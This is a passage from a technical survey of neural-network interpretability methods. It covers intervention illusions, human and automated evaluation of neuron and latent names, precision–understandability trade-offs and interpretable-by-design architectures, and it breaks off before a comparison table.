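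Suppose k is 2 and three latents have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. Only the two highest scores are kept, so the activations are 5, 3 and 0. If an intervention lowers the middle score from 3 to 2.8, the third latent replaces the second, and the activations become 5, 0 and 2.9. The usual graph predicts 5, 2.8 and 0, so it misses nearly all of the change. Li defines a latent's margin as the distance its score would have to move to change which latents are selected.

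Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Li's correction, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top k again. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

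The correction made predictions of the model's output worse. Li put the predicted latents back into the model and measured how well they reproduced the intervention's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

The fixed error term explains this result. When one latent replaces another, the reconstruction jumps even if the model's own activations barely change. The reconstruction error also changes, cancelling most of the jump. Li's test kept the error at its old value, so the full jump passed to the rest of the model. An explanation can therefore correctly predict which latents will switch on and off but get the effect on the output wrong, because it treats the error as constant.

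It is uncertain how far this applies to the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, whose latents use JumpReLU. JumpReLU also makes activations jump when they cross a threshold, but Li didn't measure autoencoders of that type. On a pair of autoencoders with ordinary ReLU latents, whose activations rise smoothly from zero, the usual graph had an error of only 0.075. Li tested the effect on the output with one task and one small model. Someone who only wants to know how the latents change can rerun the model, which was faster than calculating the margin graph for the 48 interventions Li timed on a data-centre processor.

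### When an intervention misleads

Experiments that change the network are the best available check on an explanation, but they can give false results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing activations along a direction can have exactly the expected effect even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Their experiments copy the activation along a direction v from one input, A, into the run on another input, B:

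new a_B = a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v.

A hidden unit can contain information about the input, or be connected to the output, without affecting the prediction. For example, suppose a network has one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the network returns x. The information passes through h₃. h₁ also contains x but has no connection to the output, while h₂ is connected but is always zero.

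Run B has x = 1 and run A has x = 5. The hidden activations for B are (1, 0, 1), and copying h₃ from A changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Copying only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output unchanged, because the output does not depend on h₁ and h₂ is zero in both runs.

But copying the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the hidden activations to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same result as for h₃. The activation along v differs between the inputs only because of h₁, and it affects the output only through h₂. A researcher who tested only this direction would conclude that it carries x through the network.

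Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier work had traced how the model uses the position of the repeated name to choose the other name, and found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes very little. The team searched automatically for a direction in that block that would make the model respond as if the names had been swapped. They also searched for such a direction in the residual stream just after the block, which does carry the position.

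Researchers measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell when they copied each direction. A reduction of 100 percent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. They then repeated the test after removing the part of each direction that can't affect later layers.

| What the researchers copied | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
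| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the direction in the MLP block had a large effect, but copying the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which later layers can't read, also eliminated most of the direction's effect. If the direction had normally carried the information, removing that part should have made little difference, as it did in the residual stream.

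MLP blocks are especially prone to this problem because they have more neurons than outputs. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on later layers. Activations can vary with the input along these dimensions without affecting the model's prediction. A search for directions that change the prediction can combine one of these dimensions with a normally inactive direction that does have an effect.

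One can object that the distinction between used and unused directions is arbitrary. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the three-unit network, where a different choice of axes would make the misleading direction the real carrier and h₃ part of the illusion. They also note that the MLP direction could be one of two real carriers whose effects normally cancel. In that case, copying only one of them would reveal something real in the network.

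They consider this unlikely for language models. They argue that almost every MLP block between two communicating parts of a model would contain such a direction, and that it is implausible for all these blocks to store the information and then cancel it out. The argument is stronger for GPT-2 small than for most models because earlier research had established where the position information travels. Without that knowledge, the copied direction's effect on the output would have looked like good evidence.

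The same problem affects attempts to edit facts in a model. Makelov and colleagues show that copying along a single direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit to the model's weights. Such an edit can change the answer by activating a normally unused pathway, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits worked equally well in layers that did not seem to store the fact.

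The experiment with the whole MLP block suggests an easy precaution, comparing a direction's effect with that of the full component. Makelov and colleagues also recommend removing the disconnected part of the direction and checking whether the rest varies between ordinary inputs. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion, which lends some support to experiments there, such as swapping "spider" for "ant".

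Interventions can also miss a real cause. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that when they disabled one component of a language model, later components that were normally inactive took over part of its role. The output then changes less than it otherwise would, so the disabled component seems unimportant even though it produced the original prediction.

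## Do people understand the variables?

The tests of precision compare an explanation with the network and involve no readers, so an explanation could pass them all with variables that nobody understands. Testing whether people understand a variable requires experiments with human participants, and the result depends on the task they are given.

Someone who looks at photographs that activate GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detector may be able to pick out another photograph that would activate it, which requires only recognising a pattern. Putting the pattern into words is harder, because "dog's ear" might describe those photographs but not other images that activate the neuron. Predicting whether the network will label a new picture "Labrador retriever" also requires knowing how later layers use the activation. Papers use "interpretability" for all three abilities, but people can have one without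 the others.

### Recognising a pattern

Borowski and colleagues (2021) introduced a widely used test of recognition. A participant sees nine photographs that strongly activate a neuron and nine that hardly activate it. She then chooses which of two further photographs also strongly activates the neuron. She doesn't have to name anything, and guessing gives a score of 50 percent. Borowski and colleagues tested neurons from GoogLeNet and found that real photographs helped people more than the kind of synthetic pictures that Olah and colleagues used as labels. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) applied the test to several networks and concluded that larger ones are no more interpretable.

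Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, adapted the test to compare neurons with dictionary variables. They collected 16,835 responses from 481 participants about two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The dictionary variables came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which Olah and colleagues had used to group neurons. For each of 80 neurons per network, the team:

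1. Collected the 300 images that activated the neuron most.
2. Factorised the activations of the neuron's whole layer on those images into ten dictionary variables.
3. Chose the variable that was most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Ranked a larger set of images by how much they activated this variable, and showed participants some from the top.

Each participant saw either only neurons or only dictionary variables across 40 trials. If a neuron mixes several patterns and the factorisation separates them, people should do better with the dictionary variables.

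### The semantic confound

Colin and colleagues noticed that people could solve many trials of the original test without recognising the pattern. Suppose a neuron responds to fish scales. The photographs that activate it most will show fish, and those that activate it least may show dogs. A participant can choose the fish over the dog by matching the animals, and would be right even if she thought the neuron detected fins or water. In one trial, the photographs clearly showed that the neuron did not detect monkeys, so people could rule out the wrong answer without knowing what the right one had in common with the examples.

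For their second experiment, the team therefore chose contrasting photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. From the 400 images that activated the variable least, they picked nine with matching labels. When too few matched, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For a neuron that responds to fish scales, the contrasting photographs might show fish whose scales are not visible. This procedure failed for only one of the 80 neurons, which the team left out. The third experiment used the same control on VGG16.

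| Experiment | Network | Matched categories | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with dictionary variables in all three experiments. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, people in the second experiment knew about 52 percent of the answers for neurons and 70 percent for dictionary variables.

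Because of the confound, high scores in the studies by Borowski and Zimmermann may partly measure how well people match categories. The confound could also have favoured Borowski's real photographs over the synthetic pictures, since it is often harder to tell what kind of object a synthetic picture contains. The control lowered the score for ResNet50's neurons by only 2.6 points, which suggests that category matching was not the main reason for people's success. However, Colin and colleagues checked the trials by hand and concluded that the control had only partly worked, so the confound's effect may be larger.

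Another problem with Zimmermann's comparison of networks is that it used only neurons. ResNet50 and VGG16 got nearly the same score with neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead by 3.6 points with dictionary variables. Its dictionary variables were also spread over more neurons than VGG16's, which is consistent with ResNet50 having more superposition. A network with understandable features can therefore do badly on a test of its neurons if it spreads each feature over many of them.

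The advantage of dictionary variables over neurons was larger in deeper layers. Measured by activation times gradient, the dictionary variables mattered about as much to the output as the neurons did, so the dictionary had not simply replaced important variables with ones that were easier to understand.

But the experiment doesn't show that people could follow a whole layer described this way. It replaced each neuron with one of ten dictionary variables, and the other nine could contain patterns that the neuron also responds to. The participants also saw examples only from the extremes of each variable's range, not the weaker activations that make up much of its behaviour.

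### Giving a variable the right name

In most human studies of neuron names, raters see the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the name fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) objects that this measures only recall (the share of strongly activating inputs that match the name) or something similar. If a neuron responds only to Labradors, the name "animal" fits all of its top images and gets perfect recall, although most animals don't activate the neuron.

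Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the named concept over a whole set of images:

ρ = average of (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c).

Here a_i is the neuron's activation on image i, and c_i is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The averages are ā and c̄, and the standard deviations are σ_a and σ_c. "Animal" would score poorly on this measure because c_i would be 1 for thousands of images with low activations.

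Asking people to label every image would have cost about $600 for each name. The team reduced this to 72 cents by mainly showing raters the images likely to affect the correlation most, then adjusting for the uneven selection. Raters were also wrong about 13 percent of the time. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, that error rate gives 87 correct sightings and 1,287 false ones. To correct for these errors, the team combined two ratings per image with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be there.

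In a test of five naming methods on 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, the average correlation ranged from 0.12 for the worst method to 0.19 for the best. Errors in the ratings probably don't explain scores this low, because the estimated correlations were off by about 16 percent or less in a trial run on neurons with unusually clear concepts. Most of these names describe only a small part of what their neurons do.

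The best method, Linear Explanations, was the only one that fitted names to the full range of activations. Two methods that use large language models to write descriptions did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods use only the top images and produce names that are too specific. Names that combine several concepts, such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", can have higher correlations but are harder to understand.

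The name given to a neuron also depends on the images used to choose it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons in a scene classifier twice, using two image collections with different labelled objects. Sixty neurons got very different names. One was named "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second.

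Even within one collection, objects that appear together are hard to separate. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used a reasoning program to find concepts that distinguish the images that activate a neuron from those that don't. For one neuron, the program returned 15 concepts, including ceiling, chair, floor, lamp, table and window. All of these appear in an ordinary furnished room, so a reader can't tell from the list which of them the neuron responds to. Dalal and colleagues then downloaded new pictures of each concept to see which ones activated the neuron. This is a better test because a picture of a lamp alone can show whether the neuron responds to lamps without the rest of the room.

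### How many concepts can people handle?

An explanation with several variables also requires people to keep track of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied this with 125 participants and explanations that scored each scene by a weighted sum of concepts. For example, "bed" raised the score for "bedroom" and "sofa" lowered it. Participants looked at a photograph, marked which of the listed concepts it contained, and saw the resulting scores for four possible scenes. They were then asked which scene the network had predicted. A separate group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

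| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people found | Network's label predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept-based explanations, the prediction in the last column is the scene with the highest score. The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation gave the network's label if someone marked every concept correctly. A participant who made no mistakes would therefore have scored 100 percent, so the drop to about 64 percent came from people's mistakes in recognising concepts.

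The participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each matched the network. Sixteen was the most popular, chosen by 33 percent, and only 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts.

This limit comes mainly from people's preferences. Their prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and the first task did not include explanations with 64. The participants also had little machine learning experience, and developers might accept longer explanations. Participants had to find each concept in the photograph themselves. A list of latents that a computer has already marked as active would require less work.

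Even so, many explanations of language models far exceed the limit. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues' method selected 257 neurons, and their six readable groups covered only 23 of them.

### Predicting what the network will do

In Ramaswamy's experiment, people could see the explanation while they made their predictions. A stricter test is whether people learn something from explanations that they can use without them. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) ran such a test with 1,150 participants. The explanations were heatmaps of the input, so the results apply only indirectly to hidden-layer variables.

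Participants studied images with the network's labels, five at a time, with or without heatmaps. After each set of five, they predicted the network's labels for seven new images without heatmaps. The researchers measured the usefulness of a heatmap method by

utility = (accuracy after training with heatmaps) / (accuracy after training without them),

so a score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped. They tried six methods on three tasks:

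- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The best method, Grad-CAM, had a utility of 1.34. After the last training session, people who had used it predicted 84 percent of the labels, compared with 63 percent for those without heatmaps.
- **Two families of leaves.** Non-experts find these hard to tell apart. Three methods helped, with utilities of 1.11 to 1.13.
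- **Two species of fox.** The network often confused them, and half of the images showed its mistakes. None of the six methods helped.

A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are but not which feature they form. The location is enough to understand a prediction based on the snow behind a husky, but not one based on a fox's face. Colin, Fel and colleagues found heatmaps less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation, although they compared only three tasks.

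A hidden-layer variable for "narrow snout" could in principle supply the missing information. But in an experiment with artificial images, concept-based explanations did not help people work out which features a network relied on.

More recent evidence on autoencoder latents is mixed. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 32 people judged whether text samples came from early or late in a language model's training. Most hints based on latents improved their accuracy, but one about diplomacy in foreign languages reduced it. Several of the sampled pairs contained no instance of that behaviour. The study concludes that latents that seem interesting to read about can be much harder to use.

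*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the prediction test, which Hase and Bansal distinguished in a 2020 paper. In forward simulation, a person predicts a network's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. The second version is closer to a test of causes, because the person can't succeed just by repeating the original output. Karvonen and colleagues ran a test of this kind with language models in place of people and found that descriptions of activations did not improve the predictions.

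### Automated scoring of names

Human experiments are too slow and expensive for a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually use language models to name the latents and test the names. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. One model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a name for it. A second model reads only the name and new texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The name's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

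Suppose the name is "legal terms" and the text is "The judge read the verdict aloud". The second model predicts 10 for "judge" and "verdict" and 0 for the other four words. If the actual activations are 8 for "judge", 6 for "verdict" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0.99. If the neuron responds only to "judge", the name is too broad, but the correlation is still 0.63.

Two cheaper versions ask for yes-or-no answers. In detection, the second model decides whether a text activates the latent at all. In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the name. A common score for these answers is balanced accuracy,

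½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of non-activating texts rejected),

which is 0.5 for guessing. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses detection with 14 texts per latent. Ten of these are random, two activate the latent most strongly, and two come from the rest of its range.

Several recent papers have compared language models' judgements with people's:

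- *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's judgements matched people's 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. Easy cases can raise a match rate, which may be why the correlation is less impressive.
- In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 latents were, without seeing the automated scores. Their pass-or-fail decisions agreed with the scores for 38 and 37 of the latents.
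- *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) compares ratings of 100 latents by people and GPT-4o on a five-point scale. Most differed by less than two points, but the paper calls these results indicative rather than definitive.

These studies support using a language model in place of human raters, but people and models can both find a wrong name plausible. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which three people used a name to choose between a text that activated the latent and a similar text that didn't. Broad names do worse on this test because they can fit both texts, as "legal terms" would if one text were about judges and the other about verdicts.

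In the crowd-sourced study of image neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues also found that SigLIP, an image–text model, ranked the five naming methods in much the same order as people did. The order was identical for the vision transformer, but for ResNet-50, one method that uses a language model moved from fourth place to second when the human scores contained no input from SigLIP. The best method came first every time, so automated scoring seems better at finding a clear winner than at ordering methods with similar scores.

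### What a high score does not show

A high score doesn't prove that the second model used the name. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on the website Neuronpedia. The activating texts were 17 tokens long, and the site had usually cut them so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. That token was therefore almost always marked in activating texts and almost never in the others. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the name, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

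Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code. If the marks in the non-activating texts were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, still slightly higher than the language models. SAEBench doesn't have this problem because its texts have no marks.

There is little evidence that the language models followed the rule. They rarely did so when it gave the wrong answer, although Chen found only 16 such cases per model. In a separate test, Chen cut texts at random positions and had a commercial model, Jev, predict the activations. The correlation was 0.331 with the right names and 0.013 with names shuffled between latents, so the names did contain information. The shuffled-name score is a useful baseline, because a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores names can do better.

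The test texts can also miss cases where the name applies but the latent stays off. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new texts intended to activate each latent and measured how often they did. Eight latents had automated scores above 0.9 but did not respond to any of their new texts. Three of these may have failed to respond because the intended trigger came at the very start of the text. Other latents responded reliably but had low automated scores, and most of those looked interpretable on inspection. Someone who keeps only latents with high scores could therefore discard useful variables and keep unreliable ones.

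High scores also don't show that the network learned meaningful features in training. Gerasimov and colleagues found well-described latents in a GPT-2 with random weights. According to the title of a paper by Heap and colleagues (2026), which Chen cites, these scores do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

Finally, the score concerns only the input half of the explanation. Chen cites Huang and colleagues (2023), who showed that a name can get a high score but miss the variable's causal role.

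## Does an understandable explanation have to be less precise?

With a fixed set of variables, a shorter explanation is usually less precise. Better variables or a network designed to be explained can make an explanation both shorter and more precise, although such networks tend to take more compute to train or to need extra labels.

Suppose that five variables contribute 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 points to the Labrador score, for a total of 8. Naming only the largest accounts for 4 of the 8 points, or 50 percent of the score. Naming two accounts for 75 percent, and naming three accounts for 87.5 percent. If the contributions A₁, A₂, … run from largest to smallest, the share that the first k of them account for is

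share(k) = (A₁ + … + A_k) / (A₁ + … + A_n).

When all the contributions are positive, each additional variable increases the share of the score explained, but by no more than the previous one did. Someone who stops at three variables leaves an eighth of the score unexplained and has two fewer variables to remember.

Negative contributions complicate this. Contributions of 6, 5 and −3 also add up to 8. But naming the first two gives 11 points, which is further from 8 than the 6 points from naming only the first.

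### How better variables improve the trade-off

Suppose the two largest contributions come from neurons for a floppy ear and a snout, and a single "dog face" variable can replace both.

| Variables named | Share of the score, original variables | Share of the score, with "dog face" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | – |

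The new variable makes the explanation more precise at every length. Similarly, in rule extraction, Towell and Shavlik's MofN rules were shorter and more faithful than the SUBSET rules. Arora and colleagues needed far fewer variables once they used an MLP's actual neurons. In both cases, a poor choice of variables caused part of the trade-off that had seemed unavoidable.

In the extreme case, a single variable called "Labrador score" would account for 100 percent of the score and explain nothing. The number of variables is therefore a fair measure of how understandable an explanation is only if each variable is easy to understand by itself.

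Better variables can't remove the trade-off completely. An explanation that may use up to ten variables can always use just nine, so the best explanation with ten is at least as precise as the best with nine. But precision may rise so quickly with the number of variables that a short explanation loses almost none of it. How quickly it rises in real networks has to be measured experimentally.

### Measured curves for sparse autoencoders

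Researchers usually plot the precision of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction against L0, the average number of latents active at each token. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues studied three language models from the Qwen3 family. For the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, they trained autoencoders at every layer with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each dictionary size, they trained a sparser version with a target of 80 active latents and a denser one with a target of 160.

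Doubling the number of active latents had little effect on the fraction of variance explained, averaged over the layers, but it generally improved the model's predictions when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals. The extra latents therefore seem to carry information that makes up little of the variance but still matters to later layers. Judging these autoencoders by variance alone would make the sparser version look almost as good as the denser one.

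The curve also depends on the part of the network. Reconstructions of the residual stream and of MLP outputs preserved the model's performance better than reconstructions of attention outputs. In the residual stream and the MLPs, reconstructions at the first two layers recovered most of the original performance. Those at the next three layers did much worse, and recovery then improved gradually towards the output. An explanation that uses 80 latents can thus be fairly precise at one layer and poor a few layers later.

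A larger dictionary did not always help. For attention outputs, autoencoders with 65,000 latents recovered performance less consistently than those with 16,000 at the same sparsity. He and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary splits stable features into less consistent pieces.

Two sparsity levels are too few to show the shape of a curve, and L0 is only a stand-in for understandability. The team mainly measured reconstruction and model performance, and left broader tests of the latents' interpretability to future work. Even the sparser setting uses 80 latents per token, more than twice the 32-concept maximum that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. But many of the 80 may contribute little to any given prediction, so an explanation wouldn't have to list them all.

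### Familiar pictures and faithful pictures

*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) introduces ClaDec, a method with an adjustable trade-off between how understandable and how precise an explanation is. ClaDec trains a decoder to turn a hidden layer's activations back into a picture of the input. If the picture shows a sweater's outline but not its pattern, the layer has probably kept the outline and discarded the pattern.

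The decoder could also cause blurring, so the researchers train a second network with the same architecture only to reproduce its input, and show its picture alongside. Differences count as evidence about the classifier only if they don't appear in this reference picture.

The decoder's training minimises

(1 − α) · Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)² + α · Loss(C(x̂), y),

where x is the original picture, x̂ the reconstruction, C the classifier and y the correct label. The first term rewards a picture that looks like the input. The second rewards a picture that the classifier assigns to the correct class. A user who wants familiar pictures sets α near 0, and one who wants pictures that are shaped more by the classifier sets it near 1.

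Schneider and Vlachos measured fidelity by training a new classifier on the reconstructions and recording its accuracy, reasoning that a faithful reconstruction should preserve the information the original classifier uses. They measured comprehensibility by the distance between the reconstruction and the input, and treated a smaller distance as easier to understand. The table shows the results for two image classifiers.

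| α | VGG: distance from input | VGG: accuracy of new classifier | ResNet: distance from input | ResNet: accuracy of new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% | 12.2 | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% | 13.3 | 90.9% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% | 34.5 | 91.1% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% | 416.5 | 91.2% |

For VGG, raising α from 0 to 0.9 increased the distance by about 11 percent and accuracy by 1.9 points, out of a possible 2.1. Raising α from 0.9 to 1 multiplied the distance by 34 and added another 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. At α = 1 the pictures were unrecognisable. By these measures there is a trade-off, but most of the gain in fidelity comes with only a small loss of familiarity.

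The fidelity term can reduce fidelity because it uses the correct label, y, instead of the label that the classifier predicted. If the classifier labels a sweater as a shirt, a high α pushes the decoder to draw something that the classifier will label as a sweater, which could hide the mistake. Replacing y with the predicted label would avoid this. Zhou noticed the same conflict between accuracy and fidelity in rule extraction.

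The comprehensibility score has a different weakness, which Schneider and Vlachos point out. An exact copy of the input would get a perfect score but reveal nothing about the classifier. They also ran a study in which 59 people, most of whom knew nothing about deep learning, compared clothing pictures with their reconstructions. The researchers judged 98 percent of the 295 answers valid. Participants most often mentioned the overall shape, and usually said the classifier had preserved it. The study shows that non-experts can describe such pictures, but it didn't compare values of α, so it doesn't show whether people understand the more familiar pictures better.

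An unfamiliar picture isn't necessarily more faithful. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, reconstructions from a ResNet's second-to-last layer were further from the input than the reference pictures were, and new classifiers trained on the reconstructions were more accurate (60.2 against 53.2 percent). Reconstructions from the last layer were also further from the input, but classifiers trained on them were much less accurate (38.9 against 50.8 percent).

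### When almost any explanation fits

An explanation can also score perfectly on precision because the researcher has allowed too much freedom in defining its variables. Take the network that outputs 1 when exactly one of the two animals in a picture is a dog. Its early layer has two activations, L for a dog on the left and R for a dog on the right. Consider two explanations of this layer:

- The layer records L and R, and later layers compare them.
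- The layer records L and D, where D means "the two sides differ", and later layers simply output D.

To test the first explanation, a researcher takes a picture with a dog only on the left, where L = 1 and R = 0, and changes R to 1. The explanation predicts an output of 0, and the network gives 0.

To test the second explanation, she takes the same picture, where L = 1 and D = 1, and changes D to 0 while keeping L at 1. To translate this back into activations, she sets R to 1, because if the left side has a dog and the sides don't differ, the right side must have one too. The network again outputs 0, as predicted. The explanation passes this test for every picture and every change, even though the network hasn't yet compared the two sides at this layer. The researcher made the comparison herself when she translated between D and the activations.

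In this example, allowing only weighted sums would rule out the second explanation, because no weighted sum of L and R equals D. Without some such restriction, the problem is very general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map between activations and variables can match any neural network to any algorithm.

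They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which can't complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a powerful enough map, an algorithm for this task still predicted the effects of interventions on the models with 100 percent accuracy, because the trained map had supplied the abilities that the models lacked.

Even precision on interventions, the strictest test of an explanation, therefore proves little unless the map is simple. Readers need the map to know what D means in terms of the activations, so the map should count towards the length of the explanation. If the map is as complicated as the network, the explanation has only moved the network's complexity into the map, where readers won't look for it.

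Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. If it doesn't, a correct explanation will look imprecise. Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In practice, a researcher can apply the same method to a network with random weights. If the score is just as high there, it is not evidence that the trained network uses the proposed variables.

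The dilemma also affects natural language autoencoders, which use language models to translate activations into sentences and back. A good reconstruction from such large models is weaker evidence about what the activations mean than an equally good reconstruction from a short linear formula.

### Networks with concepts built in

The methods so far look for a simple explanation of an already trained network. Another approach is to train a network whose computation is easier to explain. The explanation can then be short and precise, but it describes the new network, which may perform worse or need more compute than an ordinary one.

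The simplest design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of the network predicts a list of concepts chosen by people, such as a bird's wing colour or the presence of bone spurs in an X-ray. The second part predicts the label from this list alone:

ĉ = h(x), ŷ = g(ĉ).

If g is a weighted sum, the output half of the explanation is exact. A doctor can also correct a concept that the network got wrong and see how the diagnosis changes. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks on X-ray grading and bird identification. The main drawback in these tasks is that someone has to label the concepts in the training examples.

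The good accuracy may partly come from leakage, in which the predicted concepts carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose a network has the concept "striped", which is true of both zebras and tigers. It could learn to output 0.99 for zebras and 0.91 for tigers, and the second part could then distinguish the two animals by whether the value is above 0.95. It would be false to explain that the network chose "zebra" because the animal was striped, since tigers are striped too.

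Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.99 and 0.91. The network would then need another concept, such as "orange", to tell the animals apart, or its accuracy would fall. A leaking model avoids this loss of accuracy, but its concepts lose some of their meaning. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage in several kinds of concept model in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, and found that the obvious remedies did not fully work.

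The first half of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts from the picture, is still an ordinary neural network. The model can show that "striped" supported the label without showing what in the picture led it to predict stripes.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) simplified the network's connections instead of prescribing its concepts. They trained language models in which most weights had to be exactly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. When a neuron has few inputs, there are few combinations of its inputs to check, which avoids the problem that slowed down rule extraction.

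For several simple tasks, the team removed everything a model did not need and examined the remaining circuit. The circuits often contained neurons that corresponded to natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them.

Making the weights sparser made the models more interpretable but less capable. At a given level of capability, larger models could be easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is very small for a language model. According to Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train as ordinary ones.

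### Parity bottleneck layers

Mack and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by making the activations sparse instead of the weights. In their ParityTransformer, a bottleneck before each MLP rewrites the activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The bottleneck resembles a sparse autoencoder but is part of the network from the start of training. The MLP receives only this sum, so whatever the bottleneck leaves out can't affect it, and its input has no unexplained error term.

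A large dictionary at every layer would normally take up too much memory. Mack and colleagues avoid storing one by calculating each direction from the entry's number, written in binary. Each coordinate of the direction depends on a fixed selection of the binary digits, and is positive if they contain an even number of 1s and negative if they contain an odd number. Entry 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first and third digits is positive, and one that uses the first and second is negative. All the coordinates have the same size, 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates in the activation vector.

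The selections come from the theory of error-correcting codes and guarantee that any two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most about 0.04 when d is 2,048. The first d entries are instead the individual activations, which keep the same guarantee and are quick to check. To find the active entries, the bottleneck checks these first, then only the entries linked to the strongest ones, and so on.

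The directions have no meaning at the start. The researchers hypothesize that the network will learn to assign a concept to each direction, because it can use only a few at a time. An ordinary sparse autoencoder instead adjusts its directions to fit a trained network.

The table compares two ParityTransformers with ordinary "dense" transformers that reached about the same loss. The last row multiplies the two rows above it.

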